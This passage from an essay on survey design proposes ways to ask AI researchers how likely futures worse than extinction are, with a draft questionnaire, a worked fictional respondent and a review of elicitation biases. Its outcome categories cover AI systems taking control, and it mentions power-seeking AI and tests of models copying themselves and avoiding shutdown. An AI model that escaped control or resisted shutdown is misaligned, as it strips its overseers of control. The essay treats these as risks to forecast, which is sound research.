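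The calculation also depends on a fixed and fairly short period. It assumes that each year in a state is worth the same however long the state lasts, and that earlier healthy years don't change how bad the state is. These assumptions are debatable for ten years of illness, and much more so for a civilisation that lasts for millions of years. The floor also becomes a problem, because it equals minus the number of healthy years divided by the number of bad ones. If a question offered a thousand years of flourishing before a million years of misery, the floor would be −0.001, and almost everyone who thought the misery worse than extinction would be recorded at that value.

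## How a separate question could be worded

Unlike a health survey, a survey about AI has to ask separately how likely each future is and how bad it would be. No existing survey does this, so the questionnaire below is an untested draft. It borrows parts from earlier surveys and forecasting questions, but the list of outcomes, most of the definitions and the order of the questions are new.

### Seven outcomes that can't overlap

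People can divide 100% among several futures only if exactly one of them will come true. Published estimates often cover overlapping events instead. One AI safety researcher gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. A reader had to draw a diagram to work out how these fit together. The published figures also don't break down the bad futures with survivors. Another reader asked for that breakdown, given the enormous difference between Orwell's *1984* and the most efficient torture possible.

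A list can also have gaps. While testing their severity scale, Saeri and colleagues raised the smallest financial loss that counts as catastrophic from $10 billion to $100 billion. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) uses the same five options as the Manifold question, and forecasters divide 100% among them. In 2025 its 230 forecasters gave AI-Dystopia 24.7% and Paperclipalypse 16.5%. But a name like "dystopia" is itself a value judgment. Another problem, which Aaronson and Barak point out in *Five Worlds of AI*, is that humanity could move from one world to another over time.

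The draft asks about a single day, exactly 100 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) first exists, because the outcome could change over time. For example, an AI might keep humans in comfort for fifty years and then kill them all. The draft defines the outcomes by whether humans are alive on that day, whether humans or AI systems are in control, and whether most minds are suffering severely.

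| | Humans | In control | Most minds suffer severely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alive | Humans | No |
| B | Alive | AI systems | No |
| C | Alive | Humans | Yes |
| D | Alive | AI systems | Yes |
| E | Extinct | – | No minds left |
| F | Extinct | – | No, though digital minds exist |
| G | Extinct | – | Yes |

Outcome G is easy to leave out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, contrasts extinction, which it describes as the end of all experience, with s-risks, in which trillions of artificial minds might suffer. A list of outcomes based on that contrast would leave out a future with both extinction and suffering.

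### What the terms have to mean

The question also needs to define "extinct". A participant in *Discussion Thread*, an EA Forum debate about whether to prevent extinction or improve the future, thought that replacement by AI successors probably didn't count as extinction under the debate's rules, but expected most people to count it. The draft counts humans as surviving if any biological human is alive. The threshold of 5,000 people that McCaslin and colleagues used would instead put 3,000 people living in misery in the same category as an empty world. The draft counts human minds copied onto computers as digital minds, so if everyone moved into a computer and enjoyed it, the result would be outcome F. The draft doesn't imply that F is bad, since respondents decide later whether it is.

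Control comes in degrees. Vinding notes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that a democratic government is "mostly in power", while even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. The draft counts AIs as in control if no group of humans could switch them off or overrule them on a major decision. A dictator with obedient AIs therefore counts as human control, a case that the term "disempowerment" leaves open. The draft doesn't distinguish between a dictatorship and a democracy unless most minds are suffering, so a survey about the concentration of power would need another question.

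A mind suffers severely if it spends most of its conscious life in pain, fear or despair strong enough to crowd out nearly everything else. This must have been true of more than half of all minds for at least ten years, which excludes a brief disaster. The ten years apply to the population and not to each mind, because a company could cause continuous suffering by running digital minds for an hour each, deleting them and starting new ones.

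The main questions count humans and digital minds but not animals. For digital minds, the draft uses Caviola and Saad's threshold, which excludes barely sentient programs. Animals would make up most of the count if they were included, since insects alone vastly outnumber people. Some respondents might also believe that most wild animals already suffer severely, and would therefore classify today's world as outcome C. Researchers who want to cover animals should ask about them in a separate question.

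AI's causal role is the hardest part to specify. McCaslin and colleagues required AI to be "a proximate cause" of the population's collapse. That requirement works for a sudden mass death but is hard to apply to the state of the world a century later. The draft instead asks respondents to leave aside disasters that would have happened without advanced AI. This excludes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's definition included. The instruction also makes the seven probabilities conditional on no such disaster happening first.

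### Asking separately what is worse than extinction

A seven-level scale in an online essay about superintelligence comes close to the missing question. The levels run from a future that achieves at least 95% of its potential value to one about as bad as physics allows, and the two lowest are worse than an empty universe. One reader gave a rare published probability for a future worse than an empty one, estimating a 30% chance if misaligned superintelligence arrives, though not of a future close to the worst possible. The reader put the other 70% on futures no worse than an empty one, mostly with little or no consciousness.

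But another reader began filling in the scale and gave up, unsure whose values to use. The reply was to use their own. That makes the question answerable, but the results don't show whether someone who answers 30% expects a more painful future than someone who answers 3%, or expects the same future and considers it worse.

The same problem occurs in Joe Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which reports how superforecasters judged his six-step argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The last step is that permanently disempowering nearly all humans would be such a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this step 95%, while the superforecasters' median was 40%. The final probability is the product of the six steps' probabilities, so this difference alone cuts it by more than half. Carlsmith considers the step largely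 a matter of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters about it.

In the draft, respondents first give a probability for each outcome. They then say whether each of the other outcomes is better than E, the empty world, about as good, worse or impossible to compare. The analyst adds up the probabilities each respondent gave to the outcomes they called worse. Respondents with identical forecasts can get very different totals, because people with different ethical views judge several of the outcomes differently.

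Some suffering-focused views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. In *AMA*, an EA Forum question-and-answer session with Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a reader described an earlier discussion of this idea, in which the most popular answer was that one day of drowning in lava outweighed an almost unlimited number of extremely happy days. The reader found such views very strange. They are easier to understand from the victim's side, since someone in the lava would give up anything to get out, and other people's happiness does nothing to help. But they also imply that a world with trillions of happy people and one such victim would be worse than no world at all. A respondent who accepts this might call every outcome worse than E, including A.

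On person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* debate similarly saw no value in ensuring that future beings exist for their own sake, and thought that preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die. Whether mass suffering is worse than extinction depends on the version of the view. Nearly everyone who will be alive a century after HLMI hasn't been born yet. On the strictest version, creating these people isn't bad even if they will be miserable, because they would otherwise not exist and so can't be worse off. Many people find that unacceptable and add that creating a miserable life is bad, even though failing to create a happy one isn't. With that addition, C, D and G are worse than E. A is arguably worse than E too, since it is bound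 to contain some miserable lives and the happy ones don't count in its favour.

A classical utilitarian judges an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering. The result will usually be negative if most minds suffer severely, though a small and enormously happy minority could make it positive. F could be the best outcome on the list if the machines are numerous and content. This approach gives clear answers about degree, which the other two often don't, but it allows some people's pleasure to offset other people's torture.

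Other respondents value humanity's survival for its own sake, or would choose D over E because somebody might eventually overthrow the AI. Under the draft wording, respondents suppose that each situation continues indefinitely, so that they don't mix a forecast of whether the AI will be overthrown into the comparison. However, the forecasts concern a single day while the ranking concerns a permanent state, so some of the probability counted as worse than extinction will belong to misery that later ends.

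Respondents must also ignore how humanity died out. A massacre would harm eight billion people, while a long decline in births may harm nobody, and for someone with a person-affecting view, this difference is most of what matters about extinction. Respondents who find the question meaningless under this instruction can choose "impossible to compare".

### Four ways to add the question

There are at least four ways to fit such a question into a survey like AI Impacts'. The times in this table are rough guesses.

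| Design | Extra time | Clarity | Comparability with older surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth answer option, "worse than extinction" | Seconds | Poor, since it mixes forecasts with values | Lost, because the old options change |
| A follow-up that divides the "extremely bad" answer | Under a minute | Good, but covers only part of the suffering | Kept |
| A chain of conditional probabilities | Three to five minutes | Good, but demanding | Kept if the old question comes first |
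| A rating of severity | Several minutes | Poor, unless people agree on how to compare harms | None |

Adding the sixth option would be easy, but it would change the task for every respondent, and the results would be as hard to compare with earlier ones as those of the reworded 2019 survey. Researchers could limit this problem by showing the new option to a random half of participants. Grace and colleagues often divide their samples this way, both to test wordings and to save time.

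AI Impacts set a precedent for the follow-up when it added extinction questions in 2022. Those questions were asked separately, so their mean answers could exceed the mean for the option they were supposed to explain. A follow-up that divides each person's answer avoids this problem. It could read: "You gave 10% to 'extremely bad'. How much of that 10% is for futures in which most people or digital minds suffer severely for years?" However, it would miss digital minds that suffer in a future the respondent called "on balance good".

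A chain of conditional probabilities can cover every future and show where people disagree, but it is easy to misuse. For example, multiplying the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's six steps gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.2%, but their overall probability for the same catastrophe was 1%.

Part of this gap could come from multiplying medians. Suppose three people estimate the probability of each of two steps. The first person answers 80% and 10%, the second 10% and 80%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but two of the three people gave answers that multiply to 8%. Analysts should therefore multiply each person's numbers first and then combine the results.

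People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid high probabilities at every step. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith's steps frame the task as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely, which may push estimates down. The draft's chain is less prone to this bias because it branches, so a low answer at any point moves probability to another outcome on the list. The draft is still hard to answer because it combines low probabilities, long time horizons and conditional forecasts, all of which McCaslin and colleagues include among the things that made their own questions unusually difficult.

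A severity rating seems the most natural way to ask how bad things could get, but a common scale requires deciding how many deaths are as bad as a permanent dictatorship, and people disagree about that. Saeri and colleagues had experts spread 100 points over five severity levels, because a single rating would not show how uncertain each expert was. Six experts had tested the scale while thinking aloud, but Saeri and colleagues still suggest a separate study to agree on the levels. Their survey was also long. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, but 21% still did not complete all three rounds.

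The chain is the best choice if a survey has time for it; otherwise, the follow-up is best. In both cases the old question should come first, because earlier questions may affect later answers. For example, the combined forecasts in the 2023 researcher survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't reach a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations had first considered several specific ones, such as surgeons and truck drivers.

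### The full wording

Question 1 is AI Impacts' existing question with its five options, unchanged. Respondents can't return to it after they move on. They then read these instructions:

- The next questions are about the world exactly 100 years after HLMI first exists. Leave aside disasters that would have happened without advanced AI.
- "Minds" means humans and digital minds. A digital mind is a computer system that has experiences and that someone could benefit or harm at least about as much as a typical human. Don't count animals.
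- Humans have survived if any biological human is alive. Otherwise they have died out.
- AI systems are in control if no group of humans could switch them off or overrule them on a major decision. Otherwise humans are in control.
- There is mass suffering if, for at least the past ten years, more than half of all minds have spent most of their conscious lives in pain, fear or despair strong enough to crowd out nearly everything else.

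The forecasts follow, one number for each:

2. What is the chance that humans have survived?
3. If humans have survived, what is the chance that AI systems are in control?
4. If humans have survived and AI systems are in control, what is the chance of mass suffering?
5. If humans have survived and are in control, what is the chance of mass suffering?
6. If humans have died out, what is the chance that digital minds exist?
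7. If humans have died out and digital minds exist, what is the chance of mass suffering?

The survey software multiplies the answers and shows the respondent the probabilities of all seven outcomes, each with a one-line description. Respondents can go back and change any of their six forecasts if a result surprises them. The last two questions are about values and about the old wording:

8. Suppose that each situation continues indefinitely, and ignore how it came about. Compared with a world where humans have died out and no digital minds exist, is it better, about as good, worse, or impossible to compare?
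9. Which of the seven outcomes did you count as "extremely bad" in question 1?

Question 9 would directly record which outcomes each person included in the lowest option, which the existing surveys do not do. A survey could add this question even without the others.

### One respondent's answers

Gita, a fictional machine learning researcher, assigns 12% to "extremely bad" in question 1. Her answers to questions 2 to 7 are 90%, 20%, 10%, 1%, 60% and 25%.

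| Outcome | Calculation | Probability | Compared with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: humans in control, no mass suffering | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99 | 71.28% | Better |
| B: AI in control, no mass suffering | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 16.2% | Better |
| C: humans in control, mass suffering | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 | 0.72% | Worse |
| D: AI in control, mass suffering | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 1.8% | Worse |
| E: humans extinct, no digital minds | 0.1 × 0.4 | 4% | – |
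| F: humans extinct, no mass suffering among digital minds | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.75 | 4.5% | Better |
| G: humans extinct, mass suffering among digital minds | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.25 | 1.5% | Worse |

In question 9, Gita ticks outcomes C to G. Together they have a probability of 12.5%, close to the 12% she gave at the start, which is all the old question would have recorded. The new questions divide the 12.5% into 4% for an empty world, 4.5% for a world without humans that she thinks is better than an empty one, and 4% for worlds she thinks are worse. On AI Impacts' follow-up about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, she might have answered 11.8% or 28%, depending on whether she counted a comfortable life under AI control.

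Someone else could share all six of Gita's forecasts and get a different total for worse-than-extinction outcomes. A person who prefers any human survival to none would count only G, which gives 1.5%. A person who thinks no happiness can make up for extreme suffering, and expects at least some such suffering wherever there are minds, would count everything except E, which gives 96%. If a survey published only these totals, the two would seem to expect opposite futures. Researchers should therefore also publish the probability of mass suffering, here 4% for all three people, which doesn't depend on how anyone ranks the outcomes. For summarizing responses, averages are better than medians because the average probabilities of the seven outcomes still add up to 100%.

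The chain would take up a large part of a 15-minute survey. If AI Impacts gave it to a random quarter of a sample the size of its 2023 sample, the chain would get almost 700 answers, slightly more than AI Impacts received for two of its three questions about extinction and disempowerment.

### Futures the draft handles badly

Suppose that 100 billion digital minds exist, and that 90 billion thrive while 10 billion are in agony. The draft's definition wouldn't count this as mass suffering, because the sufferers are a minority. If humans are alive and in control, the future would count as outcome A, together with the best futures imaginable, even though more minds would be in agony than there are people alive today. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth would leave the same problem for larger populations with a smaller share of victims. It would be better to add a question: "What is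 the chance that more than eight billion minds are suffering severely on that day, whatever share of all minds they are?" The answer has to stay separate from the other seven probabilities, because such suffering could occur in any outcome except E, but the question would cover many of the futures that s-risk researchers have in mind.

Conversely, a few thousand survivors in misery after a collapse count as mass suffering in C or D, just as a trillion tortured minds do. The draft records the share of minds that suffer, and the extra question gives some information about their number, but neither measures how intense the suffering is beyond the threshold. Asking about intensity would bring back the difficulties of the trade-offs in health surveys.

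Counting humans and digital minds together also causes a problem. If an AI kept eight billion humans in misery while a trillion digital minds enjoyed themselves, the future would count as B. Many people would call that future worse than extinction, though a classical utilitarian might call it wonderful. Asking about humans and digital minds separately would fix this, but forecasters would have to make at least two more conditional forecasts.

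It can be unclear what counts as one digital mind. A thousand identical copies of a program might be a thousand minds or one mind running a thousand times, and a program that runs a hundred times faster than a brain may have a century of experience in a year. If the fast minds suffer and the slow ones don't, a count of minds could show that most are contented even though most of the experience is painful. Counting hours of experience instead would handle this better, but those hours would be harder to define.

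Respondents who doubt that software can feel anything will give a low answer to question 6, and so will those who expect no computers to outlast humanity. Their answers look the same even though the first reason is philosophical and the second is about engineering. This doesn't affect the probability of suffering, but researchers who want to know why answers differ would have to ask about machine consciousness separately.

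Asking about only one day also misses some outcomes. If an AI tortured humanity for eighty years and then stopped before that day, the answers would not reflect it, nor would they reflect extreme suffering that began in year 101. Asking about a second day, 1,000 years after HLMI, would catch some later disasters, but it would double the number of forecasts and require people to make them about a world they can hardly picture.

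## Whether answers to a separate question could be trusted

Gita's answers look precise, but someone who had never thought about digital minds could give equally precise ones. The futures being forecast are unlikely and unfamiliar, and nobody can check the forecasts for a century. A separate question about mass suffering could easily produce a percentage that reflects the questionnaire more than anyone's beliefs.

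### Whether a new option creates its own probability

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the options on a form affect the probabilities people assign to them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many out of every 100 failures each reason would explain. The full diagram had six named causes and a seventh branch called "all other problems". Other participants saw a diagram with three of the named causes missing. Failures from those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have grown by whatever the missing causes received in the full version. It grew far less:

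| Diagram | Average share for "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| All six named causes | 7.8% | – |
| Starter, ignition and vandalism missing | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system and other engine faults missing | 22.7% | 61.1% |

Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found a similar pattern when they asked Stanford students about causes of death. On average, the students gave a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. This tendency to give an event more total probability when its parts are listed is called the unpacking effect. Their explanation is that a list reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook and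 makes each one more prominent.

Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people begin by dividing the probability evenly among the options and then adjust too little for what they know. People's answers therefore depend on how the researcher has divided up the possibilities, a bias called partition dependence. In Fox and Clemen's five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

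All this counts against adding a sixth answer option. Suppose a respondent believes there is a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, including a 0.5% chance of something worse than extinction. Suppose also that their answers are a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on these beliefs and 10% on an even split across the options. With six options, an even split gives each one 16.7%, so the respondent reports 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 16.7, or about 2.1%, for the new option. That is about four times what they believe, and most of it comes from the number of options on the form.

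The follow-up question, which asks people to divide their "extremely bad" answer, gives a more accurate result. The same respondent first reports 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5% for "extremely bad". The true share for worse-than-extinction futures is a tenth, and a 10% pull towards an even split raises it to 14%. The reported probability for these futures is therefore 14% of 6.5%, or 0.9%. This is still too high, but it cannot exceed the respondent's answer for "extremely bad".

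The chain of conditional questions has no such limit. Each question has two possible answers, so forecasts are pulled towards 50%. If Gita's six forecasts each moved a tenth of the way to 50%, her probability of mass suffering would rise from 4% to 8.9%. Nobody knows how strong the pull is for AI researchers judging the distant future, but they have less evidence than a mechanic looking at a car, so a tenth could be too low.

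The old question isn't neutral either. "Extremely bad" is one of five options, so an even split gives it 20%. If AI Impacts merged it with "on balance bad", an even split over the remaining four options would give all bad outcomes 25% instead of 40%. Any choice of categories influences the answers. A combined option also makes the error from the car experiment more likely, because people tend to leave out what the form doesn't mention.

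Listing the parts doesn't always make people less accurate. In Tversky and Koehler's study, about 92% of deaths had natural causes, so the list moved the students' estimates for natural causes closer to the truth. Their estimates for unnatural causes got worse, rising from an average of 32% to 53% when the true figure was 8%. Mass suffering could resemble either case, as a real danger that people forget or a remote one that becomes vivid when somebody mentions it. The argument for the follow-up question is that it leaves the old answer intact and limits how much probability the survey's format can add.

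### From 5% to one in 15 million

People also have trouble estimating very small probabilities, and the chance of a future worse than extinction may well be very small. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public with college degrees. Some estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median was 5%. Others completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing the odds of various unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues put the gap between the two formats at almost a factor of a million.

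It is hard to believe that either group had a firm opinion. A percentage box suggests answers between 1 and 99, while a list of freak accidents suggests odds of one in millions, and most people seem to have answered accordingly. A public survey about mass suffering could report 2% if it asked for a percentage and one in 50 million if it used a different answer format, and there would be no obvious reason to prefer either result.

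The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which one mattered. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one reader blamed the format, since people mostly see odds like "1 in a million" when something is very unlikely. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test that would show some people tiny probabilities as percentages, such as 0.0003% for dying from lightning, and show others the probabilities of ordinary events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five.

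An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants were less easily swayed than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had blamed the format agreed, but pointed out that the public's answers had changed by a factor of a million, so experts could be a hundred times steadier and still change their answers by a factor of 10,000.

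AI researchers' answers also depend on how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability that HLMI would be feasible by certain years, and others for the year by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. However, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little. If high answers came only from inexperience with small probabilities, one would expect the opposite. But people may also think about the subject more because it worries them, so this is only weak evidence that the answers can be trusted.

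In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of improbable events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. He still considers the numbers useful for comparing groups and for giving people in policy debates a common starting point.

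A question about mass suffering is probably also most useful for comparisons. A survey could ask which is more likely, extinction or mass suffering, and by what factor. If a format shrinks both probabilities a thousandfold, someone who would have reported 2% and 0.2% will report 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500,000, which still makes extinction ten times as likely. The comparison would be unreliable if the format affected the two answers differently, but researchers can check that by asking different people in different formats.

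But a ratio isn't enough to calculate expected values. Ben's 3% chance of a future worth −3,000 lowered his expected value by 90 points. A one-in-a-million chance would lower it by 0.003. Multiplying a survey's small probability by an enormous harm should therefore give a result as unreliable as the probability.

Some critics would stop collecting these numbers for policy purposes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes that case about extinction, while accepting that clear evidence of such a risk might arrive too late. If the critics are right, policy should use neither a separate question about suffering nor the 5% for "extremely bad", so their argument gives no reason to prefer the merged question to a separate one.

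### Scoring forecasts that nobody can settle

Karger and colleagues warn that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk poorly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Mass suffering has the further problem that observers might never agree on whether a machine suffers. But AI Impacts has never been able to check the answers to its question about "extremely bad" outcomes either, and a survey can record opinions without rewarding accuracy. Being unable to check answers matters if it makes respondents careless, or if readers want to know whose forecasts deserve more weight.

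One remedy is to reward people for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) call this *Reciprocal Scoring*. Two groups forecast the same question separately, and each person's penalty is (*q* − *m*)², where *q* is their answer and *m* is the other group's median. Each person therefore does best by giving the median they expect. If everyone expects the other group to think hard and answer honestly, the easiest way to predict its median is to think hard about the question too. On questions with checkable answers, this incentive produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

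The rule works less well for someone with an unusual view. A researcher who has studied digital minds may see a 4% chance of mass suffering but expect the other group to say 1%. The rule rewards the researcher for writing 1%. And if all the forecasters expect each other to dismiss the idea, they can all write 0% and get a perfect score.

The tournament therefore asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of others' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted the others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They might have better judgement in general, or they might only have known what the other participants were like, so the result doesn't establish that the lower forecasts are more accurate.

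Another remedy is to let a panel of experts decide later what happened. In November 2025 the institute had a problem with a question of this kind on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average forecast was that 23% of members would choose "rapid", which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

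Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it should both answer 30%. The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". A superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others may have too, so the 23% is hard to interpret even with the corrected description.

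Its researchers chose the unusual wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but they can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. That is a fair defence of the report, but readers mostly wanted to know what the experts themselves expected. One critic suggested asking people for both their own probabilities and their predictions of the panel's answers, which would have avoided the confusion.

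With mass suffering, the difference between a forecaster's own probability and the share of a future panel they expect to believe it is happening could be much larger. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance that most digital minds will be suffering severely in 2060, and expects 40% of the panel to believe this if it is true and 10% if it is false. The expected share is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5%, more than twice the forecaster's own probability, and 9.5 of those 11.5 percentage points come from the case where the panellists who believe it are wrong.

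The forecaster's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is 11.5% if the penalty is the square of the error, and 10%, the median of the possible shares, if the penalty is the size of the error. Under the second rule, it would be 10% whether the forecaster saw a 5% chance of mass suffering or none, so a reader couldn't tell from the answer which of these the forecaster believed. And if an AI kept humanity in misery, there would probably be no panel, or none that could vote freely.

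### Watching for signs before 2030

Forecasters can instead name near-term events that would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues built their 75 questions about extinction this way. Equivalent questions about suffering might be whether a major AI company will publish tests for distress in its models, whether any country will pass a law protecting digital minds, or whether a government will use AI to make a revolt practically impossible.

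Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of mass suffering and a 10% chance of one of these events by 2030. Their estimate for mass suffering would rise to 6.5% if the event happened and fall to 1.5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.1 × 6.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2. If the forecaster instead said the estimate would stay at 2% without the event, they would be contradicting themselves. The questions can therefore be used to catch careless answers immediately, years before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

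Near-term questions are unlikely to settle the larger disagreement. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that sceptics and people concerned about AI were about 25 percentage points apart at the start of the 2023 study. The best near-term question would be expected to close only about one point of that gap.

Part of the reason is that people expect different things to happen. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that independent testers would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but since they didn't expect it, they didn't expect to change their minds. The same could happen with suffering, because someone who thinks software can't feel anything won't change their mind because of a company's distress tests, whatever the results.

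### Whether asking could do harm

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) argues that spreading true information can cause harm, and a survey about mass suffering could do so in several ways. It might give a cruel person ideas or distress the people who answer it. It could also produce a headline about the chance of hell on Earth, which would make the rest of the survey easy to ridicule. Worse, it might lead a reader to conclude that human extinction would be a relief.

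The risk of giving people ideas depends on how detailed the question is. "Most people or digital minds suffer severely for years" describes an outcome but not how to bring it about, and novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have published far more explicit scenarios for decades. An open question asking thousands of AI researchers how this might happen is riskier. If a survey includes one, someone should read the answers before publishing them. This would make the data less open, but the probabilities could still be public.

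Distress and ridicule are easier to measure. AI Impacts could warn respondents about the question, let them skip it, and count how many skip it or quit. If even a few per cent quit because of the new question, AI Impacts would have a good reason to put it at the end or leave it out, because it defends the survey partly by noting that 95% of participants finished.

The danger that someone will favour extinction deserves more attention. A survey that published only "the probability of futures worse than extinction" would invite readers to weigh survival against extinction. If it also published the much larger probability that most people will live decent lives, a reader would have to ignore that figure to conclude that humanity should end. The forecasts also give reasons for work that nearly everyone can support, such as preventing permanent dictatorships and learning whether AI systems can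 suffer. Withholding the forecasts has risks too, because policymakers who see only extinction figures have no reason to check whether a safety measure makes a terrible kind of survival more likely.

### A test with three wordings

Most of these worries are about how people respond to wording, so an experiment could address them. AI Impacts could randomly assign its participants to three versions of the five-option question that differ only in the words after "extremely bad":

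- The first group sees the current example, "human extinction".
- The second group sees "human extinction or permanent mass suffering".
- The third group sees "human extinction through war, disease or loss of control over AI".

The third version serves as a control. It is longer and more vivid than the first but adds no new outcome, since the first already covers extinction through war. If the average answer rose equally in the second and third groups, the extra detail would be the likely cause. If it rose only in the second, many people had probably been leaving suffering out of their answers to the first version.

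How many people would this take? In 2023, the answers to AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 3 points between two groups. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The usual formula for the size of each group is

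*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² ÷ 3² ≈ 843.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Three groups of 843 make 2,529 people, and 2,704 answered the five-option question in 2023, so a survey of that size would be just large enough to detect a 3-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many people, about 7,600 per group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Since the 2023 mean was 9%, a 3-point change would be a third of the mean, and a smaller but still interesting change could go unnoticed.

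The same participants could then divide their "extremely bad" answers, again in randomly assigned versions. Half would use two parts, mass suffering and everything else. The other half would use three, human suffering, the suffering of digital minds, and everything else, with a rule for futures that include both kinds of suffering. People with real opinions should give suffering about the same total in both versions, while people who simply split their answers evenly would give it 50% in the first and 67% in the second.

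| Result | Effect on the case for a separate question |
|---|---|
| Mentioning mass suffering raises the average by at least 3 points more than mentioning causes of extinction | Supports it, because the old wording makes people overlook suffering |
| Both longer versions raise the average by about the same amount | Weakens it, because extra detail alone creates probability |
| All three averages are about equal | Leaves it open, because people may or may not have counted suffering all along |
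| The share for suffering is about the same with two parts and three | Supports it, because the answers don't depend on the number of boxes |
| The share rises from about 50% to about 67% | Undermines it, because people are splitting their answers evenly |

The third row is the easiest to misread. Equal averages would show that the old total is fairly robust, but only the division could show how much of that total is for extinction, and only if the division passed its own test.

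Researchers could also vary the definition, asking some participants for the chance that more than half of all minds suffer severely and others for the chance that more than a tenth do. The second must be at least as likely as the first, and most people should rate it clearly higher. If the two groups gave the same average, they would probably be reacting to the word "suffering" without considering how many minds suffer. Researchers could also ask a few hundred people the same question again a month later. Someone who answers 0.1% in May and 5% in June, with no relevant news in between, doesn't have a stable opinion.

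If the division failed these tests, AI Impacts shouldn't publish a probability of mass suffering. It could still ask people which outcomes they had counted as "extremely bad", because they would only have to report what they were thinking of a minute earlier, not estimate small probabilities.
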